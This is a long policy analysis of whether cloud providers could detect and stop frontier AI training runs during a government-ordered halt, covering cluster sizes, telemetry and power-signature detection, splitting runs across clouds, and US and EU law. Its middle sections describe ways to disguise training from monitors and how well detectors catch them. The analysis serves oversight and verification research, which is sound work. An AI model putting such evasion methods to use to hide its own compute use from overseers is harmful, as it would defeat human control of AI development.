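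Good methods don't spread to every company immediately, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although its initial training used more data than any other model's. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' latest improvements. A company with a large cluster not covered by the halt might also fail to match the frontier because it lacks the know-how.

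These points favour the lower end of the range, but even a threefold yearly improvement would make a fixed limit outdated fairly quickly. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

### How to judge whether the leverage is eroding

Three measures follow from this, and they are more informative than the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips.

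The first figure is the size of the largest uncovered cluster, in H100e. Linked sites should count as one cluster if a single developer can use them together. This size should be compared with the number of chips needed for a run above the limit.

The second is how many firms an order must reach to keep every uncovered cluster below that size. Orders to five firms would reach most of the world's compute, but reaching Colossus 2 would take at least one more. The number of firms will rise if new owners build many clusters of 100,000 H100e or more, even if the hyperscalers' share stays the same. It will also rise as algorithmic progress makes smaller clusters relevant.

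The third is the number of months until uncovered developers match the frontier as it stood when the halt began. A simple estimate is:

months = 12 × ln(F ÷ U) ÷ ln(g × a)

Here F is the size of the largest frontier run when the halt starts, and U is the size of the largest run an uncovered developer could carry out then. That developer's available compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. If U is already as large as F, the answer is zero.

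The table below uses both of Barnett's rates of algorithmic progress and shows two cases. In the first, uncovered developers get no additional chips. In the second, their largest cluster grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which the record for a single site has grown since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Frontier run compared with the largest uncovered run | Algorithmic progress per year | Months with no new chips | Months with 3.3-fold growth |
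|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3-fold | 25 | 12 |
| 10 times larger | 60-fold | 7 | 5 |
| 100 times larger | 3-fold | 50 | 24 |
| 100 times larger | 60-fold | 13 | 10 |

Stopping the supply of new chips roughly doubles how long a halt holds if algorithmic progress is slow, but adds only two or three months if progress is fast. Reducing the largest uncovered cluster from a tenth to a hundredth of the compute needed at the frontier doubles the time in every case. The formula assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and that uncovered developers have the same methods as everyone else, so it probably underestimates the time for a developer with less know-how.

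A halt that covered only the five hyperscalers would delay frontier training little, if at all, today, because SpaceX's Colossus 2 could complete a run close to the top of the estimated frontier range in 100 days. If the halt also covered SpaceX, and the two sites with no listed owner turned out to be covered too, the largest known uncovered site would have about 270,000 H100e and could perform about 9×10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the largest frontier runs now use 5×10²⁷ operations, uncovered developers would need 4 to 18 months to catch up. If those runs use only 10²⁷ operations, that site could match them almost immediately.

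## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it switch off?

The argument's second premise is that the companies holding the chips can detect a training run above the limit and stop it. A cloud provider can stop a run by locking the customer out of its machines. Detecting one is harder, because providers don't normally look at their customers' code or data, and the same chips can train a model one week and serve users the next.

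### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to catch money launderers and airlines to check passengers. They gave providers four roles:

- **Securing systems.** Providers protect model weights, algorithms and data from theft. This matters for a halt because anyone who stole a half-trained model could carry on training it elsewhere. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary cloud security would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers.
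- **Keeping records.** Providers store information about who their customers are and how much compute they use. They already do this to send accurate bills and catch fraud.
- **Verifying customers' activity.** Providers check that customers are who they claim to be and that their jobs match what they have declared.
- **Enforcing rules.** Providers limit or withdraw a customer's access to compute.

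Heim and colleagues rated both record keeping and cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible". They were more cautious about verification, but thought providers could probably recognise large training and inference jobs and estimate how much compute each used. They saw no way for a provider to check which model a customer was running, or to block a particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data.

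### Checking who the customer is

A provider has to know whose jobs it is running before it can apply an order to them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a scheme based on banks' identity checks on their clients. It would apply only to customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, initially set at about the number used to train models such as GPT-4. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would check these against government registers and ask what the compute was for.

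Providers would keep checking customers after they signed up. A provider might notice, for example, that a customer had rented chips to run a finished model but that its usage looked more like training. It would report customers that matched a government's "high-risk" profile and could refuse to serve them.

Governments don't need this scheme to find OpenAI or Anthropic, whose contracts with cloud companies are public. It would be more useful against a developer that rented chips through shell companies after a halt began. A customer can also split a large job among several accounts to keep each one below the threshold. Bank customers split their transactions in the same way when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends assuming that a cloud provider's apparently separate customers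 may all be working for one actor.

Banking also shows that such a rule achieves little without enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators failed to enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in early 2024. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI hardware and rated such checks "near-term" rather than "currently deployable". A single provider could run them without much technical difficulty, but a customer it turned away could split its work among several other providers.

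### What providers observe without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues list four kinds of information that providers collect, or could collect, without inspecting code or data.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer mislead the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name, bank details, location of logins | Yes, with false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
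| Cluster activity | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip activity | Use of each chip's cores and memory | Yes, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |

Most of what a cloud provider can see is ordinary business information. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collected cluster and chip data to improve their services. Network traffic can help a provider tell which machines are working together, since those that exchange a lot of data are probably on the same job. It can also help distinguish a large training run, which exchanges little data with the internet, from a public chatbot, which constantly sends answers to users.

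In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Chip-hours as an upper limit

The hardest information to falsify is the bill. Providers charge for chips by the hour, and a customer's chip-hours put a ceiling on how much training it can have done:

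maximum operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

A cloud provider can calculate from a customer's bill the largest training run the customer could have done on the rented chips. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could perform at most about 5×10²⁶ operations, the size of Grok 4's training run. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 10²⁶. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model, trained fifty or served a chatbot.

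This is a good way to rule out customers. If a halt banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, any customer that had used fewer than 14 million H100-hours (about 6,500 H100s running for 90 days) could not have completed a forbidden run with that provider. Heim and colleagues expect each provider to have few customers with enough compute for a frontier run, so the provider could rule out nearly all of them.

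The ceiling can't rule out a forbidden run by the frontier developers themselves. OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 would provide 14 million H100-hours in about eight hours. Its bill would be large enough to cover a forbidden run whether it was training a new model or only answering users' questions, so the provider has to find out what the chips are doing.

### Telling training from inference

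In April 2026, Ansari considered automatic classification of jobs ready for use with cooperative customers, but not with customers who might disguise their work. Nobody had systematically tested it on disguised jobs, and nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Ansari cites a classifier that was 95% accurate at identifying training. But Heim and colleagues, the source for that figure, describe it as the accuracy of telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs, rather than of identifying training.

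Three studies published since then have tested the distinction between training and inference directly, including against disguised training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using up to eight chips at a time. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from other work, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips, even when it had not seen that type of disguise before. It did worst, and caught only 43% to 87% of the training, when the evader had studied an earlier version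 of the classifier and used a trick the new version hadn't seen.

These results assume that the readings are genuine, but software the operator controls could invent them or replay ones recorded during a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. The step in which the chip updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise.

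Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier that hadn't been trained on the disguise it was tested against still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise hides updates to a small set of added weights among long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in power raised this to 98% or more. But they tested only one chip, and a real cluster would need a great many sensors.

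A single meter for a whole site would be much cheaper. Chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A site with no large training run would still have about three false alarms a day, so the paper also presents a test that combines the evidence from a whole day.

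Only one of the eight disguises worked well: varying how much work the chips did between updates. It could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, it increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%, and a cruder version increased it by 267%.

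The simulations are a weaker basis for policy than the recordings from real chips, because Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a large AI site. They point out that a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and that an operator might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inference on large batches of data can produce a similar rhythm.

The more serious limitation for a halt is that a provider can detect training without knowing how large the run is. The halt would permit smaller experiments, which can set off the same detectors, so a developer's research cluster could trigger alarms every day without breaking the limit. The provider would also need to know the number of connected chips and the length of the job to estimate whether the run was too large.

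Other apparent clues are unreliable, including the precision of the numbers a workload uses. Some people expect training to use higher precision than inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have also trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All of these methods work best when a model learns from a fixed set of data. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch of attempts. Most of this process can be inference, in which the model generates text.

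Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect measurements of how much of each training round is spent generating the model's attempts. Earlier studies found about 70%, 85% or, for very long answers, over 90%. In their own smaller test, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. The software that generates the attempts is the same software that companies use to serve customers.

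The new detection studies provide little evidence about this case. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no reinforcement learning, Rahman and Tajdari list none among their runs, and Kimpson and colleagues only simulated training in which all the chips repeat the same short cycle.

Suppose a developer uses 80,000 chips to generate attempts for a model to learn from and another 20,000 to update its weights. A classifier might label the first group inference and only the second training, so the provider would estimate the run at a fifth of its real size. An order could address this by counting compute used to generate training data towards the limit, but the provider would still need to recognise which chips were generating that data.

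Network traffic might help a cloud provider tell reinforcement learning from running a model for the public. In reinforcement learning, the machines running the model send its attempts at tasks to the machines that update it, and get new weights back after the updates. A service for the public sends its answers out of the data center and doesn't need new weights every few minutes. But developers also run a lot of inference internally for permitted research, so a lack of outside users wouldn't prove that a forbidden run was under way.

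### Whole machines and encrypted workloads

Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, which makes chip readings less trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system. A customer that controls both is more like the data-center operators in their study, who could tamper with the readings unless the hardware prevented it. The provider would still have billing records, and Heim and colleagues note that it could measure each machine's power draw and the traffic between machines without access to the software.

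Many newer processors, including the H100, can run a job inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that uses encryption to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. This prevents the provider from reading the job, which it isn't supposed to do anyway. The provider can still see how many chip-hours it bills the customer for, how much power the chips draw, and how much data they exchange.

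The same technology could eventually make verification easier, because a protected chip can produce a signed statement of what software it is running. A customer could then prove that a job was inference without revealing the model. The technology isn't ready for frontier training. Ansari reports that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over many chips, and that using it to enforce rules still requires research and development. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the protected mode is also uncommon in commercial AI services. Neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offers protected inference to customers, although both companies have some of the underlying technology. The paper suggests that providers could comply with a requirement to offer protected inference, given two or three years to prepare.

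### Developers that use several clouds

A provider can see only its own machines. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has built what its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" to assign work among them. According to Forlini, this software works with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic presents it as a way to save money and depend less on any one supplier, but it would also help Anthropic move work away from a supplier that had received a halt order.

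Spreading one run over several clouds at once is still difficult, for the reasons given in the previous section, but using them one after another is simpler. A developer could train a model with one provider, save its state, copy it to another provider and continue. Suppose the developer needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If it spent about 33 days with each of three providers, each would see only a third of the operations.

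To catch this, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers look at the rate of compute use as well as the total. A customer with 29,000 connected H100s could reach the limit in 100 days, so a provider could flag that customer at the start, even if the customer planned to leave early. The rate test fails if the developer splits the chips into smaller groups at several providers. Someone would then have to add the groups together to detect the total.

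Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to identify such customers, but warn that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. The simplest solution is probably for each provider to report its largest customers' chip-hours to the government, which can add them up. This would also avoid giving Google and Amazon more information about rival developers.

### Carrying out a halt

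Suppose the US government ordered Oracle to stop OpenAI from training above 10²⁶ operations at Abilene. The order would have to define a training run precisely, including whether it counts reinforcement learning attempts and operations performed before the halt. The government would also have to give OpenAI's other cloud providers the same order at the same time, because OpenAI could quickly copy a half-trained model to another cloud. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only about two terabytes at 16-bit precision.

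Oracle would then identify the accounts. That would be easy at Abilene, where OpenAI is the known customer. Elsewhere, Oracle would have to look for subsidiaries, shared owners and companies that rent chips from it on a developer's behalf.

The next step is to stop the forbidden jobs. Oracle can revoke OpenAI's access to any or all of its machines, but it may not know which machines are part of which run. It could require OpenAI to declare what each group of machines is doing, and check the declarations against power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues propose this approach, with automatic checks and follow-up questions for doubtful cases. OpenAI would have a strong reason to cooperate if Oracle would otherwise shut everything down.

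Ansari rates access control by cloud providers "currently deployable", the highest of four feasibility grades, because providers already routinely suspend customers. Ansari's main reservation is about jurisdiction, since a customer can move to a provider in a country with weaker rules. Cloud providers also have no control over chips that a developer runs on its own premises. The rating is for denying a customer access, which doesn't require the provider to pick out one job among many.

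Oracle would also have to keep the run from restarting. If it left the chips idle, it would lose their rental income. If it rented them to someone else, the new customer might train a frontier model, so the order would have to cover whoever used the chips next. Or it could let OpenAI keep the chips but divide the cluster's network so that no job could use too many of them. A group of 10,000 H100e running at 40% utilisation could perform only about 9×10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers in nine months. Abilene would be split into roughly a hundred such groups, which could still run smaller experiments and serve users.

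A great advantage of dividing the network is that Oracle wouldn't need to distinguish training from inference. Ansari calls using outside equipment to limit cluster size "near-term". These limits could fail if OpenAI learned to train across the separated groups of chips with very little communication, so Oracle would have to restrict or monitor traffic between the groups.

Finally, somebody has to check that Oracle has obeyed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes five types of policy for keeping a data center within an agreement:

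- verifying what the chips are doing
- auditing declared training runs afterwards
- building limits into the hardware
- approving jobs before they start
- bringing chips together in monitored sites

Inspectors could begin with the first two by visiting the site and installing their own power meters instead of relying on Oracle's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving the data center, for use in later audits. If asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. Google is both the provider and the developer, so some kind of outside check would be essential there.

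### Stopping everything or only training

A total cut-off avoids most of these problems, and inspectors can confirm it fairly easily because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. But it would also cut off the developers' users, about a billion of them in OpenAI's case.

A total cut-off would stop more permitted work at some developers than at others. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic appears to devote a larger share to research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus puts its compute costs at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and serving customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third.

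Some people could keep using OpenAI's models through Microsoft even if cloud providers cut off all of OpenAI's accounts. But the machines that OpenAI doesn't operate have only about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself uses, so they couldn't take over all of its users.

Given these splits, providers could compromise by cutting each developer's compute to roughly what it needs to serve its users. Anthropic would lose about two-thirds of its chips. This would also stop a lot of permitted research, but providers wouldn't have to classify individual jobs, and most users might notice little difference.

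The remaining chips would still be enough for a frontier run. A third of the compute that Anthropic was using in December 2025 is about 400,000 H100e, which could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about five weeks. Anthropic would have to stop serving customers to do that, and everyone would notice. Diverting a tenth of those chips would be much less obvious, and that tenth could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days. So providers would still have to monitor the chips they left running.

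## Which laws could make a cloud provider stop a customer's training run?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union clearly lets a government order a cloud provider to stop a customer's training run because of the run's size. Some existing rules require companies to collect information about their customers and report to the government, and others let the government forbid companies to serve particular customers. To halt frontier training, a government would need the power to order training runs stopped, whoever the customer is.

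The US government has a few narrow reporting rules. Since November 2026 it has also had a strong power to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips in foreign data centers. But it would have to rely on emergency statutes to stop an American developer's training run in Texas, and no president has used those statutes in this way.

### Duties to know and report

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. Under the terms described in *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have had to report the run, along with the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which models the rule covered. Only foreign customers would have been reported, so the government would not have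 received reports on OpenAI or Anthropic.

The department based the proposal on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and an earlier order from President Trump's first term. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. The earlier order, which concerns the identities of foreign customers, stayed in effect but had not led to a binding rule by spring 2026. At that time, cloud providers still did not have to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article in the science-policy journal *Issues*.

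The article's main example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government. The university used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud, although US rules barred it from buying the chips. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents. The university spent only about $28,000, through an intermediary, so a reporting threshold designed for frontier training would not have covered the purchase. The case is good evidence that nobody was reliably checking identities, but we can learn little from it about whether a frontier run could go unnoticed.

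Export licences impose some reporting duties. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Applicants must certify that they have customer checks and safeguards on remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) explains. They must also list any intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These duties apply only to the licensed chips, not to chips that an American company buys for use at home.

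The Biden administration had planned a broader system. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, a cloud provider was supposed to ask certain customers whether they intended to export the model they were training. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The repeal also removed an export control on model weights. That control might have helped with a halt, because without it a developer that had to stop in the United States could copy a half-trained model to a data center abroad.

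### The power to keep Chinese companies off AI chips

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but not renting chips to them. The Commerce Department said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

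This left a large gap, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them from a nearby data center. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell these chips even to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the department confirmed in guidance described in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

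In mid-November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on November 19. The rule requires a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced AI chips, but doesn't ban renting as such. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying the chips in these ways needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

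That threshold is low. Export officials rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100's rating is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2.6×10²⁴ operations in 100 days, about 1/200 of the number used to train Grok 4.

Chinese customers might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several places. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked" data centers together, which are those whose networks let them share work and data as a single system. A company that wanted 100,000 H100s without a licence would need more than 130 unlinked sites, which would be nearly useless for a single frontier run.

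Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", so part of the threat is losing access to more chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) adds that data centers and chip exporters must check whether customers have direct or indirect ties to the listed countries. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so somebody will have to check how those customers use the chips as well as who the customers are.

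A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

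#### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally makes a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This forecast was made a week after the rule took effect, and some of Moonshot's suppliers may still get licences. The forecast was also for a delay rather than a halt. A developer with other chips can keep training more slowly, and Moonshot presumably has some in China. Still, doubling the time between releases would be a large effect for a rule that doesn't restrict a company's domestic computing.

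The US government could also act against Moonshot by name. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the company of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Calcalist reports that Moonshot denied training its model on another company's outputs.

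Financial sanctions would be a more direct way to cut off cloud access than the Entity List. Sanctions can bar US companies from providing any service to the target, while the Entity List mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology.

#### Remote access in Congress

Congress has considered writing the control on remote access into statute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access through the cloud. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), and the Senate was still considering it in spring 2026. The bill could give the government firmer grounds to stop Chinese companies from renting chips located in the United States, as Shenzhen University may have done. Because it covers only foreign access, it wouldn't help the government stop an American developer.

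#### Chips abroad and chips at home

The November rule may be more useful for a halt than its subject suggests, because the Commerce Department issued it without a new statute and put it into effect three days after releasing the text. The department could presumably write a similar licence rule for any foreign data center that hosts training above a stated size, whatever the customer's nationality.

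Such a rule could even reach chips that are already installed. Export law treats a change in how a chip abroad is used as a new transfer, which can require a new licence. But the law defines these transfers as taking place within a foreign country, so the definition doesn't cover chips that have never left the US. The US government therefore seems to have clearer legal power over an Nvidia chip in Malaysia than over the same chip in Abilene, Texas.

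### Emergency powers over a domestic run

The president would need authority from a statute to order Oracle to stop OpenAI's training at Abilene. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Two existing statutes are the most plausible sources of that authority.

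#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can use it to block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

The government's lawyers could argue that both conditions are easy to meet. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers already relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Foreign spies might steal the weights of a dangerous model, and foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank, own part of OpenAI.

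OpenAI's lawyers would probably have the better argument. A halt would mainly address a danger created by an American company's own work. Owning shares in a company doesn't normally give an investor an interest in the computers it rents. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the president couldn't use it to impose tariffs.

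The Act would work much better against a foreign developer that rented chips in the United States.

#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. The Act does not require a foreign threat or a foreign owner. Most of its powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

Biden's order requiring companies to report large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. A president could issue a similar order as long as that power remains in the Act. This is probably the easiest of the missing reporting duties to restore.

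A halt would need the Act's stronger power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The argument for using it this way is that cloud computing is plainly a service and a data center is plainly a facility. The government has also used such powers to stop production before. In 1951 it used the Act to ban the manufacture of colour televisions for general sale, to save materials for the war. In 1942, under an earlier wartime law, it closed gold mines so that their miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The Supreme Court later held that the government didn't owe the mine owners compensation.

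However, officials in both cases wanted the resources for something else, while an order that left Oracle's chips idle would allocate them to nobody. The Act also allows control over the civilian market for a material only if the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Courts might also require clear authorisation from Congress before a president shuts down a large part of a major industry, as the Supreme Court has for other decisions of great economic importance.

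The government could try to get around this by buying the compute. The Act allows it to place priority orders, which a supplier must fill before its other contracts, and protects the supplier from being sued for breaking those contracts. The Defense Department could, in principle, order so much of Abilene's capacity that OpenAI had too little left for a frontier run. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, all 1.02 million H100e would cost about $22 billion a year. The department would also need a real defence use for the capacity, because buying it to leave it idle would invite the same objection.

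An emergency order might stay in force for days or weeks while a court considered it, but a lasting halt looks unlikely to survive the court's ruling without a new statute.

### State laws and the EU AI Act

Three American states and the European Union have laws specifically on frontier AI. All four impose their duties on the companies that develop models.

| Law | Applies from | Who has the duties | Main duties and powers |
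|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Risk assessment, documentation, fines, withdrawal of a model from the market |

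None of the state laws appears to put duties on a company merely because it rents out chips. Google is subject to them as the developer of Gemini, but that doesn't make its cloud business responsible for Anthropic's training. The laws would still help slightly with a halt, because a state might learn about a dangerous run from a safety framework or an employee's report before the run finished.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. The bill mainly required operators to have this capability, and left open when a government could make them use it.

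In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so a cloud company such as Oracle is not a provider when it only rents out the machines used to train the model.

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI developer, test its model, require it to reduce serious risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission could find out about a run while it was still going on.

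The EU AI Act gives the European Commission little power to stop a training run. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer willing to give up European customers can avoid most of the Commission's powers. The Commission might argue that its power to demand risk reduction lets it pause further training of a model already on sale, but that would be a strained reading of the Act, and it wouldn't cover an unreleased successor.

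### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would order developers to stop. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The law would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

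The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke or evaded the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions or helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

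This would settle whether the government could halt domestic training, but not what a cloud provider would have to do. The summary includes no duty for compute providers to monitor customers or cut them off. A provider that knowingly hosted a banned run might be helping someone evade the law, and the prison terms would give its managers a strong reason to refuse such runs.

The definitions are also hard for a provider to apply. Oracle can measure how many chips OpenAI uses, but it can't tell whether the resulting model will deceive people. To halt training through compute providers, the new agency would have to turn the ban into limits a provider can measure, such as operations per run or chips per cluster.

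The bill has not become law and faces opposition. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favours action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The week the sponsors published the bill, Trump told the United Nations that the United States was in a race for superintelligence and would stay ahead.

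### Constitutional limits on monitoring

Even a clear statute would have to respect the US Constitution. Lu argues that some ways of making cloud providers monitor their customers would violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. These objections concern how a provider finds a forbidden run and don't prevent the government from ordering the provider to stop it.

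#### Searching a customer's data

Lu separates records about a customer's account from the customer's own data. Courts have long held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), for example, the Supreme Court allowed the government to collect the numbers someone had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and compute purchases the same way. A government could therefore probably require Oracle to report chip-hours, which is enough to rule out nearly all customers.

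Code, training data and model weights are different, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a container and argues that a customer who uses it can reasonably expect privacy. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into an obscure language, and that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect people from a government that manages to translate what it already has.

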